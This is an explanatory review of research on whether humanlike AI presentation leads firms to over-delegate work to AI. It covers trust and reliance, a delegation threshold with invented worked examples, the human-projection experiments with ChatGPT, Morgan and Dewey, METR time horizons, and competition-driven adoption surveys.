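# Does seeing AI as humanlike lead firms to automate and delegate too much?

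## What over-delegation means and how humanlikeness could cause it

Companies now give artificial intelligence (AI) systems work that employees used to do, from answering customers to writing software. Some of these systems only answer questions, while AI agents also take actions in software on someone's behalf, such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's record. Delegation means giving an AI system a task or a decision, with or without human review. Over-delegation means delegating when the system's measured reliability, the costs and the stakes together do not justify it. Measured reliability is the system's success rate on the firm's own kind of task, which the firm can learn only by testing.

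Many AI systems converse like people, and some have a human name or job title. One explanation of over-delegation is that managers assume a system that seems human has a human's competence, so they give it more than it can do. A rival explanation is that firms delegate because their competitors do and because they expect the systems to improve. Others argue that firms more often delegate too little. There is little direct evidence on firms. Most experiments observe individuals, so it matters whether a finding concerns individuals, managers or whole firms.

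### Trust, reliance and delegation

In everyday speech, trusting a machine can mean thinking well of it, following its advice or leaving it to do the job. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Intentions and practical constraints affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automated controller and still not switch it on, because there is no time or the effort outweighs the benefit.

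People can also rely on AI more than their opinion of it would suggest. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated human experts as the better source of knowledge but turned more often to AI, which they found socially easier to approach. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept AI advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. They conclude that trust scores do not show whether people do this. Executives' survey statements that they trust AI are therefore weak evidence of what their firms delegate to it.

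People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. One cause of such failures is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss its errors, because it came from a machine. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion when people refuse an algorithm's help even though it performs at least as well as the alternative.

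Delegation involves more than taking advice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a transfer of authority to carry out a task, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. Someone who takes advice still decides each case, while a firm that delegates decides once, in advance, about thousands of cases that nobody has seen yet. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) observes that most earlier research kept the human as the decision maker and used the AI as an assistant on tasks the researchers chose. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Such findings apply only indirectly to a firm's choices about delegation.

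### When delegation is the right choice

A system does not have to match a person before delegation makes sense. Suppose that a task is worth V when it succeeds and costs L when it fails. A person succeeds at rate h and costs cH per task. The AI system succeeds at rate p and costs cA, plus m for monitoring, where p already includes any errors that the monitoring corrects. The person's work is then worth hV − (1 − h)L − cH per task, and the system's work pV − (1 − p)L − cA − m. The system comes out ahead when

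p > h − (cH − cA − m) / (V + L).

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. It equals the person's success rate minus the ratio of the money saved to the total difference in value between a success and a failure. Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed a similar criterion in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000). For fault-detection tasks, they compared a person and a machine by how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and by what those mistakes would cost.

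In an invented example, h = 0.98, V = 10, L = 90, cH = 6, cA = 1 and m = 1. The saving is 4, the difference between success and failure is 100, and the threshold is 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.94.

| Who does the task | Success rate | Expected value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.98 | 2 |
| AI system, as the firm believes it to be | 0.96 | 4 |
| AI system, somewhat worse than the person | 0.95 | 3 |
| AI system, as it really is | 0.90 | −2 |

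If a firm believes p is 0.96 when it is 0.90, it expects to gain 2 per task by delegating but loses 4, and would do better to leave the task undone. At p = 0.95, delegation is right even though the system makes two and a half times as many errors as the person, so a higher error rate alone does not prove over-delegation.

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a failure. If a failure cost 990 instead of 90, the same saving of 4 would lower the threshold by only 0.004, to 0.976. The rule also uses the same failure cost, L, whether the person or the system causes the failure. Where one software fault can repeat across many cases before anyone notices, the firm should set a higher L for the system than for the person, which raises the threshold.

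Few managers make this calculation explicitly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an older and simpler model, in which people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In both versions, the choice depends on beliefs about how often the system and the humans would succeed, so a manager can over-delegate by overrating the system or underrating the staff.

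### Humanlike cues and perceived humanlikeness

Anthropomorphism occurs when an observer attributes human traits, such as understanding, intention or competence across tasks, to something that is not human. Humanlike cues are features of the product, such as a name, a voice, a chatty style or a job title. AI employee framing is a strong version of these cues, in which a firm or vendor presents an AI agent as a member of staff, with a name, a role or even a place on the organisation chart.

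Writers on the subject often use one word for both a humanlike cue and the perception of humanlikeness. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on robots, Phillips and de Visser (2026) show why the difference matters. Designers can add humanlike features and get the response they wanted, or add a face and find that people still see only a machine. People also sometimes read intentions or a personality into a machine that nobody designed to seem human, which Phillips and de Visser call emergent anthropomorphism. So if a firm removes an AI agent's name, much of the impression may remain.

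The effect of a humanlike cue can also depend on which other cues accompany it. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports a division of these cues into identity cues such as a name or gender, verbal cues such as small talk, and nonverbal cues such as a typing indicator or a delayed reply. In experiments, nonverbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less human, but they made it seem more human when combined with a name or a conversational style. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of a decision-support system that differed in photo, name and writing style, and found that writing style mattered most. Which version people saw accounted for about 1.6 percent of the variation in how humanlike they found the system, so people evidently perceived the same design very differently.

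### Why people see machines as human

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo explain some of that variation with a three-factor theory in *On seeing human* (2007). First, people know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and they apply this knowledge when something brings it to mind. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to *are you looking at me*, a Chicago Booth article on Epley's research. Second, people want to understand and predict what is around them, and human motives offer a ready explanation. Third, people want company, which makes lonely people more inclined to see machines as humanlike.

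*Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, reports five studies in which people anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when it seemed unpredictable or when they had an incentive to master it. If the wish to predict has the same effect with office software, erratic errors could make a system seem more human, even though they are a reason to delegate less to it. Loneliness is less likely to influence a purchasing committee.

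A separate line of research, "computers are social actors", concerns behaviour more than belief. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review experiments in which people unthinkingly applied social rules to computers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) stresses that people did so even while denying that computers deserved such treatment. In one of these experiments, which comes close to modern office work, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank twelve objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, discuss the ranking with a computer and then rank the objects again. The researchers told some students that they and the computer belonged to the "blue team" and, independently, told some that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer.

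The team label had no detectable effect, but students who shared an evaluation with the computer rated its information more highly and moved their rankings closer to its suggestions. The computer had no superior expertise for them to detect, since it gave every student the same information and derived its ranking mechanically from the student's own. This suggests that calling an AI agent a teammate may matter less than tying someone's results to its performance.

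It is uncertain how far such findings apply to present systems. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a founding experiment of the field, in which people rated a computer more favorably when they entered their rating on that computer than when they used another one. The original scores were 5.6 and 4.5 out of 9, from about ten people in each group. Heyselaar tested 132 people and found 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar attributes the change to social responses fading once a technology stops being new. However, the replication tested only politeness toward desktop computers, and a desktop computer of the 1990s did not hold conversations.

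### From a humanlike system to a firm's decision

For humanlikeness to cause over-delegation through what people believe, four things must happen in sequence. Cues must make the system seem more humanlike, and this must lead people to believe it is more reliable. That belief must then change what someone decides, and their decision must become the firm's decision.

The least certain psychological step is the one from seeming human to seeming reliable. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that humanlike design made an AI system seem more human to users but didn't change how competent they thought it was. The effect seems to depend on which human traits people attribute to the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of ChatGPT by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming.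 Participants who credited the chatbot with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with emotions were slightly less likely to. This is a correlation among individuals, and the participants may have been right about what the system knew. A friendly persona might therefore do little to increase delegation unless it also makes people think the system is clever, or assume that tasks easy for a person are easy for it.

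Raising the believed success rate changes a firm's decision only if the belief crosses the threshold. In the invented example, a persona that raises it from 0.88 to 0.92 does not change the decision, because both figures are below 0.94. An increase from 0.93 to 0.95 reverses the decision. Small effects on belief could therefore matter a good deal for firms that are close to indifferent and not at all for the rest, so it is risky to infer the effect on firms from a laboratory average.

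A manager's impression of AI usually meets budgets, pilot projects, legal review and colleagues who disagree before it shapes a firm's decisions. These checks can filter the impression out, but it can also go unexamined if everyone has seen the same demonstration. Freire and colleagues argue that executives who describe AI as "creative" or "intelligent" in a human sense may base strategic decisions on unwarranted assumptions about its competence. They present this as a risk and give no figures on how often it happens.

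Humanlikeness could also harm a firm without changing anyone's estimate of the AI's reliability. If an AI agent looks like a colleague with its own job, the people around it may feel that the work is the agent's responsibility and check it less. Suppose, using the same invented figures, that the system alone succeeds at a rate of 0.90 and that a reviewer, at a cost of 1 per task, finds and corrects half of its errors. Together they reach 0.95, and delegating is the right choice. If the reviewer starts approving output unread, the rate falls back to 0.90 and the firm loses 4 per task compared with using a person, even though nobody was wrong about the system itself.

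The social-response experiments make this second route plausible, because participants changed their behaviour even though they knew they were dealing with a machine. Freire and colleagues also cite work by Petersen and Almor, who found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument changes how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. However, that finding is about blame after the event, so it is only indirect evidence about how much effort a reviewer makes beforehand.

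The test for both routes is whether the firm would have delegated less, or checked more, if the same system had seemed less human. The system must be the same because a more capable one tends to seem more human and also should be given more work. A finding that firms that talk about AI in human terms also delegate more therefore proves little on its own. Researchers can change a system's name, photo or job title without changing its answers, but they cannot do this with fluent language, which is a modern chatbot's strongest humanlike cue and also much of what the chatbot is for.

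The test shows whether humanlikeness caused a firm to delegate, while the threshold shows whether delegating was a mistake. A firm that knows its system succeeds only 90 percent of the time and deploys it anyway to keep up with a rival has over-delegated, but not because of humanlikeness. Humanlikeness can also lead a firm to delegate when it should. Suppose a sceptical firm puts a system's success rate at 0.92 when testing would show 0.97, and keeps the work with its staff. If a pleasant voice and a human name raise the firm's estimate to 0.95, it delegates because the system seems human, and it gains 3 on every task.

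## The case that humanlikeness makes firms delegate too much

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this position. It argues that people judge AI as they would judge a colleague, by assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that a chatbot has a mind. A manager who projects sees an AI system do something difficult, concludes that it can do the simple work too, and hands over both.

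### How people infer ability from success and failure

Dreyfuss and Raux start from an ordinary way of judging people, which they call the ability model. Within a field such as mathematics, each person has one level of ability and each task has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Test designers use such models to score school exams.

In the model, some results also reveal more about a person's ability than others. Almost everyone succeeds at easy tasks, so success at one reveals little, while success at a hard task is impressive because few weak candidates manage it. Failing a hard task reveals little because many able people do, but they seldom fail easy ones, so failing an easy task looks like strong evidence of low ability.

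Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that a new colleague is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong colleague succeeds at 98 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, and a weak colleague at 80 percent and 20 percent. An observer who sees one result and revises the odds by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, reaches these conclusions:

| Result observed | Chance that the colleague is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
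|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success on an easy task | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Success on a hard task | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Failure on a hard task | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Failure on an easy task | 0.09 | 0.24 |

This reasoning is sensible for people, and projection means applying it to AI too. In the model, a task's perceived difficulty for AI is λ times its difficulty for people plus (1 − λ) times its real difficulty for AI, where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the person considers only human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux do not insist that this is irrational, since someone who knows little about a system needs a starting point and human difficulty is a natural one. But it misleads when the system's failures follow some other pattern, because failure on a task people find easy then reveals no more about the system than failure on one they find hard.

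Dreyfuss and Raux assume that humanlike features, such as a name, a voice or a conversational manner, raise λ by making people project more. Earlier research on how people treat machines makes this plausible, but it is still an assumption. One of the paper's experiments is meant to test its consequences.

### Why a firm that projects adopts AI for everything or nothing

Suppose a firm has two types of task, one that people find easy and one that they find hard. It can give either type to its staff or to AI. It knows how well its staff perform, but it learns about the AI only from the tasks it delegates to it.

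If the firm projects fully, it sums up everything it sees of the AI in a single level of ability. It therefore expects the AI to do either better than the staff on both types of task or worse on both. Such a firm will not settle on dividing the work between the AI and the staff, even when that would be best.

The success rates that Dreyfuss and Raux used in an experiment show how far a firm can overestimate an AI by judging it as it would a person. People succeeded at 78 percent of the easy tasks and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded at 66 percent of both. Suppose a firm first gives the AI only the hard tasks, then predicts its success on the easy ones with the logistic curve that test designers commonly use, assuming that tasks hard for people are also hard for the AI. Because the AI scored 66 percent where the staff scored 23, the firm would expect it to succeed at about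 96 percent of the easy tasks. It would then hand those over too, although its staff do them better.

The firm then sees the AI succeed at 66 percent of both the easy and the hard tasks, which no single level of ability can produce. The level that fits best implies about 90 percent on the easy tasks and 42 percent on the hard ones. Because 90 percent is higher than the staff's 78, the firm leaves the easy tasks with the AI, which makes about one and a half times as many errors on them as the staff did. Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The firm's choice is best given its belief, and its belief fits the results of that choice better than any other belief its faulty model allows.

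A firm that is pessimistic about AI can also keep rejecting it indefinitely, because without using it the firm never sees results that would prove it wrong. When Dreyfuss and Raux extend the model to technology that improves over time, firms that see AI as humanlike adopt it later than they should and then use it too widely.

A firm can escape the trap by recording errors separately for each type of task and believing the results. The theory therefore applies best to firms that judge a system by its overall record or by a few striking results. It also describes full projection, and a firm that projects only partly may still divide the work correctly.

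### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics assessment and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person. Its success on a problem had almost no relation to how hard people found it. They then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's answers and another 222 for accurate predictions of a randomly chosen person's answers.

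Participants' predictions of ChatGPT's success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in a problem's difficulty for people, about half as much as their predictions about people fell. They expected ChatGPT to solve roughly 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest. Their average prediction of 80 percent was very nearly right, but they overrated ChatGPT on problems that people find easy and underrated it on the rest.

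A firm could make this mistake without noticing, because its overall forecast would look sound. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) makes the related theoretical point that a model with very good average accuracy can still be hard to use productively when its reliability varies from prompt to prompt and users cannot tell where it is weak.

Participants also revised their predictions as the ability model implies. Each saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and then reconsidered a forecast about another. If the problem they saw was 80 points harder for people, a success raised the forecast by about 13 points more, and a failure lowered it by about 6 points less. The participants were members of an online panel predicting how ChatGPT would do on mathematics problems, and they had not yet delegated any work to it.

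### A named assistant and a black box

The delegation experiment comes closer to a firm's decision. Dreyfuss and Raux offered some participants an AI called Morgan, with a humanlike logo, answers that appeared as if being typed, and descriptions in the active voice. Others got an AI with the same success rates, which the researchers called a "black box" and described without reference to a person. For each of 60 problems, half from each type, participants chose between a human and the AI. They saw whether their choice succeeded and earned three cents if it did. Finally, they decided for larger stakes who should solve ten more problems of each type.

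With Morgan, 34 percent gave the AI everything, against 15 percent with the black box. The share who divided the work correctly was 55 percent with Morgan and 73 percent with the black box. The success rates show what each decision was worth:

| Final decision | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the easy tasks, AI the hard ones | 78% | 66% | 72% |
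| AI does everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| People do everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| AI does the easy tasks, people the hard ones | 66% | 23% | 44.5% |

Full adoption, which gave the AI everything, lowered success by 6 points compared with the best division of work, while refusing the AI lowered it by 21.5. If a change of presentation moves 19 people in 100 from full adoption to the best division, average success across the group rises by only about 1.1 points.

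People and AI also cost the same in the experiment, which is rarely true in a firm. Under the threshold rule, a firm should give the AI the easy tasks too once the saving per task exceeds 12 percent of the difference in value between a success and a failure. The saving in the earlier invented example was 4 percent, so full adoption would still be over-delegation there. It could be the correct choice where errors do little damage and wages are the main expense.

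The experiment isolates the effect of presentation better than a comparison of real products could, because the AI performed equally well in both conditions. But the two groups had only 59 and 58 members, so the main result is a difference between about 20 people and 9. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 4 to 35 percentage points. The participants were not managers, and no colleagues or budget constrained their decisions. Dreyfuss and Raux also chose success rates to make over-adoption likely, so the 34 percent figure does not estimate how common it is in business.

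They had run the same design earlier with 150 and 159 people. Full adoption was again lower with the black box, but the correct division was no more common. They concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, and in the second sample they labelled the two types as grade-school and high-school problems. The correct division was then more common with the black box (p = 0.046). Their explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the first result.

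The name "black box" is also not neutral. It may make people wary, and the study had no third group with an AI described simply as software. Participants initially expected Morgan to solve 89 percent of the easy problems and the black box to solve 75 percent. By the end, these figures had fallen to 71 and 61 percent, while the true figure was 66 percent. The gap may exist because Morgan made people too optimistic or because the black box made them too pessimistic.

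General optimism does not seem to explain the whole effect. When Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for initial expectations, the effect on full adoption stayed at about 20 percentage points. In the earlier sample, people who expected 10 points more of Morgan on easy problems also expected, on average, 4.5 points more of it on hard ones. For the black box, the corresponding increase was only 1.5 points. Projection would produce this pattern, because people who project infer performance on both types of problem from one underlying ability.

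### When projection makes people use AI too little

Projection can also drive people away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey picks its replies from a stock that humans have checked, so it gives sound advice but sometimes answers the wrong question. Asked about the best car seat, it once explained where in the car to install one, and another time discussed brands of baby food. Parents rated the two replies equally useless but thought a reasonable person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

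The researchers showed 905 parents and prospective parents three useful exchanges with the chatbot, Dewey, and then two in which it made mistakes. One group saw more reasonable mistakes and the other saw stranger ones. The stranger mistakes reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of the group that saw strange mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Within three weeks, about 6 people (1.3 percent) in the strange-mistake group had used it, compared with about 15 (3.3 percent) in the other.

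Dreyfuss and Raux consider this rejection a mistake, because users rate most of Dewey's answers as very useful. But the participants had seen only five exchanges and could not have known that. The strange mistakes were also arguably safer than plausible ones. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice about baby food won't act on it, but might act on a wrong answer that sounds sensible.

The experiment complicates the case against humanlikeness because, if a humanlike presentation makes people project more, its effect on delegation depends on which results they see. A polished solution to a hard problem encourages them to delegate too much. One absurd failure at a simple task may lead them to abandon a system that would have served them well, much as in algorithm aversion.

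### Do people generalise this way elsewhere?

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence of projection in people's behaviour. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The attempts included one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

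More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People who had seen the tool fail at easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and people who had seen it fail at hard ones bid 25 cents, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

This is evidence against a large effect, but Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 5 cents and could easily have missed a smaller one. Easy errors did lower people's stated expectations of AI in general, so projection may have affected beliefs without changing the bids. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. If projection weakens with familiarity, it should matter less for firms that have used AI for some time.

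The pattern of errors was also unusually easy to learn, because participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and all the errors came at one end. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a very unhumanlike pattern of failures if they can see the pattern clearly, as they do with a calculator, which is excellent at arithmetic and can do nothing else. A firm with years of mixed office work has no such ordered sequence to learn from.

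Research on questions from many fields also supports the case. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people revised their beliefs about whether a model would answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, a language model could learn to predict the changes, and wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change beliefs.

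Vafa and colleagues conclude from this that a model at least as good as another on every question can still perform worse in use, because people's expectations may fit it less well. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users give the first model only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. They assume the second can do all mathematics, so they also give it single-variable calculus and get wrong answers.

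Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight of them with the expectations people would form after seeing one answer. GPT-4 matched those expectations best when users needed 50 or 90 percent confidence to rely on a model. When they needed 99 percent, it came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model.

Projection could therefore do the most harm where errors are most serious, but at that level the eight scores were very close together. The comparison also used a statistical model of people's beliefs, not observations of people deploying AI systems. Participants judged unnamed models in a survey, so the results concern how individuals generalise, not whether a humanlike persona makes them do so more.

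People also carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy between quite different kinds of work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30, 60 and 90 percent respectively. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Participants then delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate, and less when they were more confident in themselves.

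Some carry-over is reasonable, because performance on one task can indicate a system's general quality. But people are slow to correct their beliefs when it misleads them. In the same experiment, participants revised their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule required, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. Firms often learn of an error much later, if at all. They could therefore keep overrating the planning ability of an assistant that writes excellent emails, even after many planning failures.

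An older study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also overestimated the agent's performance relative to their own. This combination of errors is the most likely to make someone delegate too broadly.

People may even project human preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. A manager may therefore correctly judge that an AI agent can select a supplier or settle a complaint, but still be wrong about how it will decide.

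All these studies concern individuals. They make it likely that people form one general impression of an AI system and apply it too widely. But of the experiments described here, only the comparison of Morgan with the black box tests whether humanlike cues strengthen this habit.

### Does human difficulty now predict AI success?

Projection is a mistake only to the extent that different problems are difficult for AI than for people. GPT-3.5's success on the mathematics problems was almost unrelated to how difficult people found them. But Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the problems to GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and both did somewhat worse on those that people found harder. Human difficulty explained only about 1 percent of the variation in GPT-4's results and 2 percent in Bard's.

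Later models give more reason to expect a connection. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures how long tasks take skilled people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this figure, called the 50 percent time horizon. The measure is useful only because the time a task takes people helps predict whether a model will succeed. When METR introduced it in March 2025, the models of that time completed almost all tasks that took people under four minutes and less than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

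Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, when the last logged update was from 8 May. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, of about 17.4 hours. Its 80 percent horizon was about 3.1 hours. The 50 percent figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. A shortage of hard tasks may be part of the reason. METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January and already found that few of the tasks were beyond the latest models.

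For software and research work, then, it is now a fairly good guess that a model that completes a long task will usually manage a short one. The over-delegation that Dreyfuss and Raux describe should become less common as this relation strengthens. But a task can take a long time without being difficult, since it may consist of many simple steps. METR's tasks are also weak evidence of how well a model would calm an angry customer or judge an unusual insurance claim.

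People can also get the order of difficulty right and still expect too much reliability. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, and the two horizons for Claude Mythos Preview imply a success rate of about 91 percent on tasks that take a person one hour. The rate reaches 94 percent, the threshold in the earlier example, only on tasks that take a person about 35 minutes or less. A manager who has watched the model finish two days' work might well assume that an hour's work is safe to delegate, but the model would fail at roughly one such task in eleven.

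### The Turing Trap

Another group of economists blames over-automation on humanlikeness, but their argument is mainly about goals and incentives and has little to do with how people perceive AI. Erik Brynjolfsson set it out in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a human's. He argues that researchers, executives and governments have all come to favour AI that imitates people over AI that helps people do new things.

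Researchers compete to match human performance because it gives them a clear target. Executives find it easiest to replace the person who does one step of an existing process with a machine, because they don't have to redesign the other steps and can compare the results before and after. Labour is also a large expense in most companies, and American tax law generally taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital. All this can lead a firm to automate too much from society's point of view, even if its managers know exactly how reliable the system is.

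Brynjolfsson's larger concern is that replacing workers shifts power to whoever owns the machines. Workers whom a machine makes more productive are still needed and can bargain for a share of the gains, but those it replaces lose that bargaining power. He calls this a trap because people without economic power may also lack the political power to change course.

Daron Acemoglu, Michael Jordan and Glen Weyl had also argued in *The Turing Test Is Bad for Business* (2021) that taking human intelligence as the template leads companies to copy what workers already do, when machines could complement workers by doing what people do badly. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that is just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers it replaces. Self-checkout machines and automated telephone menus are examples.

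A so-so technology is a system whose success rate is only just above the delegation threshold. The firm gains a little by adopting it, and its former employees may lose a great deal. That may be bad for society, but it is not over-delegation as defined here, because measured reliability, costs and stakes justify the firm's choice. A less humanlike presentation would not prevent it either, since a company that automates its call centre to save on wages would do so whether or not the software had a human name.

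Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb dispute the premise that aiming at human performance is harmful. In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), they argue that when AI automates one task, it can raise the value of skills that many other workers already have. For example, London taxi drivers spend years learning the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which hurt those drivers but allowed many more people who already knew how to drive to earn money from it.

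If they are right, nobody can tell whether a system will help or harm workers by asking whether its designers set out to imitate a person. A firm can imitate a human skill and create work for people who lacked it, or build a tool to assist its staff and then rely on it for tasks it does badly. Their reply weakens the inference from a humanlike design goal to too much automation, but it does not show that firms automate the right amount, and it does not address Brynjolfsson's point about taxes.

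## The case that competition and expectations explain it better

Brynjolfsson's argument concerns automation that is profitable for the firm but harmful to society. Competition may also push a firm to delegate more than is good for the firm. On this view, executives hand work to AI before its measured reliability justifies it because their rivals are investing and they expect the systems to improve, regardless of how human the systems seem. Economists have tested the claim about rivals by telling only some firms how many of their competitors use AI.

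### How firms respond to news about rivals

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms estimated what share of similar companies used AI or robotics. A random half then learned the share from the previous year's survey, and all the firms stated their own plans for 2027.

Most firms had guessed far too low. Learning the real figure raised the share that planned to use robots from 37.6 to 44.3 percent, but had no detectable effect on plans to use AI. The share planning to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2. These estimates are imprecise, so increases of 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI remain possible.

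A second experiment did find an effect on AI. *Innovation without Borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used a survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission, covering 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. Each firm estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI, in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Half the firms then learned the real shares.

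| | Cullen and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in the information | AI and robotics combined | AI |
| Average underestimate of domestic rivals | 24.6 points | 14 points |
| Outcome | Share of firms planning any use by 2027 | Share of the firm's investment planned for AI in the next 12 months |
| Without the information | Robots 37.6%, predictive AI 48.1%, generative AI 52.2% | 8.33% |
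| Effect of the information | Robots +6.7 points, no significant effect on AI | +1.8 points |

Baumann and colleagues then separated the influence of domestic rivals from that of foreign ones. Across the sample, each additional point in a firm's belief about domestic rivals added 0.57 points to its planned AI investment, while beliefs about foreign rivals had no significant effect. The method compares firms that began with the same error. In the paper's illustration, two firms both underestimate their rivals by 10 points, and one learns the truth and raises its belief by 8 points, ending up only 2 points too low. If that firm also plans 6 points more AI investment than the other, each point of belief adds 6/8, or 0.75, points of investment.

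The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The Italian experiment asked whether firms planned to use AI at all, and around half already did, which left less room for an increase. The European experiment found an effect on how much firms would invest, but its estimate for whether they would invest anything was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. News about competitors may therefore do more to increase investment by firms already committed to AI than to lead other firms to adopt it.

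In both cases a manager, often a senior executive, reported the firm's plans, which can fall through. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German firms for a year after telling some of them about AI's documented productivity gains and about adoption in their industry. The informed firms were more likely to have adopted AI a year later where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This is rare evidence that a manager's belief about AI can affect what a firm does, and it suggests that the manager's authority matters.

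A firm can spend more on AI and still test it carefully, so more investment does not necessarily mean over-delegation. In the experiments, most firms underestimated how much AI their rivals used when they had no outside information, which weakens the case that fear of falling behind is to blame. But more than half of the firms in the European sample had fewer than 15 employees, and executives of large companies may watch their competitors more closely.

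### Competition and learning

Baumann and colleagues set out two reasons why a rival's investment should matter. In a simplified version of their model, without foreign firms, a firm's best level of investment is

k = (1 − s) × expected productivity of AI + s × expected investment by other firms.

Here, s lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the return on a firm's investment depends on what other firms invest. The competition channel works through the second term. A firm invests more when it expects others to, so that it doesn't fall behind, even if its opinion of AI stays the same. The learning channel works through the first term. Other firms may know something about the technology, so news that they are investing raises the firm's own estimate of how productive AI is.

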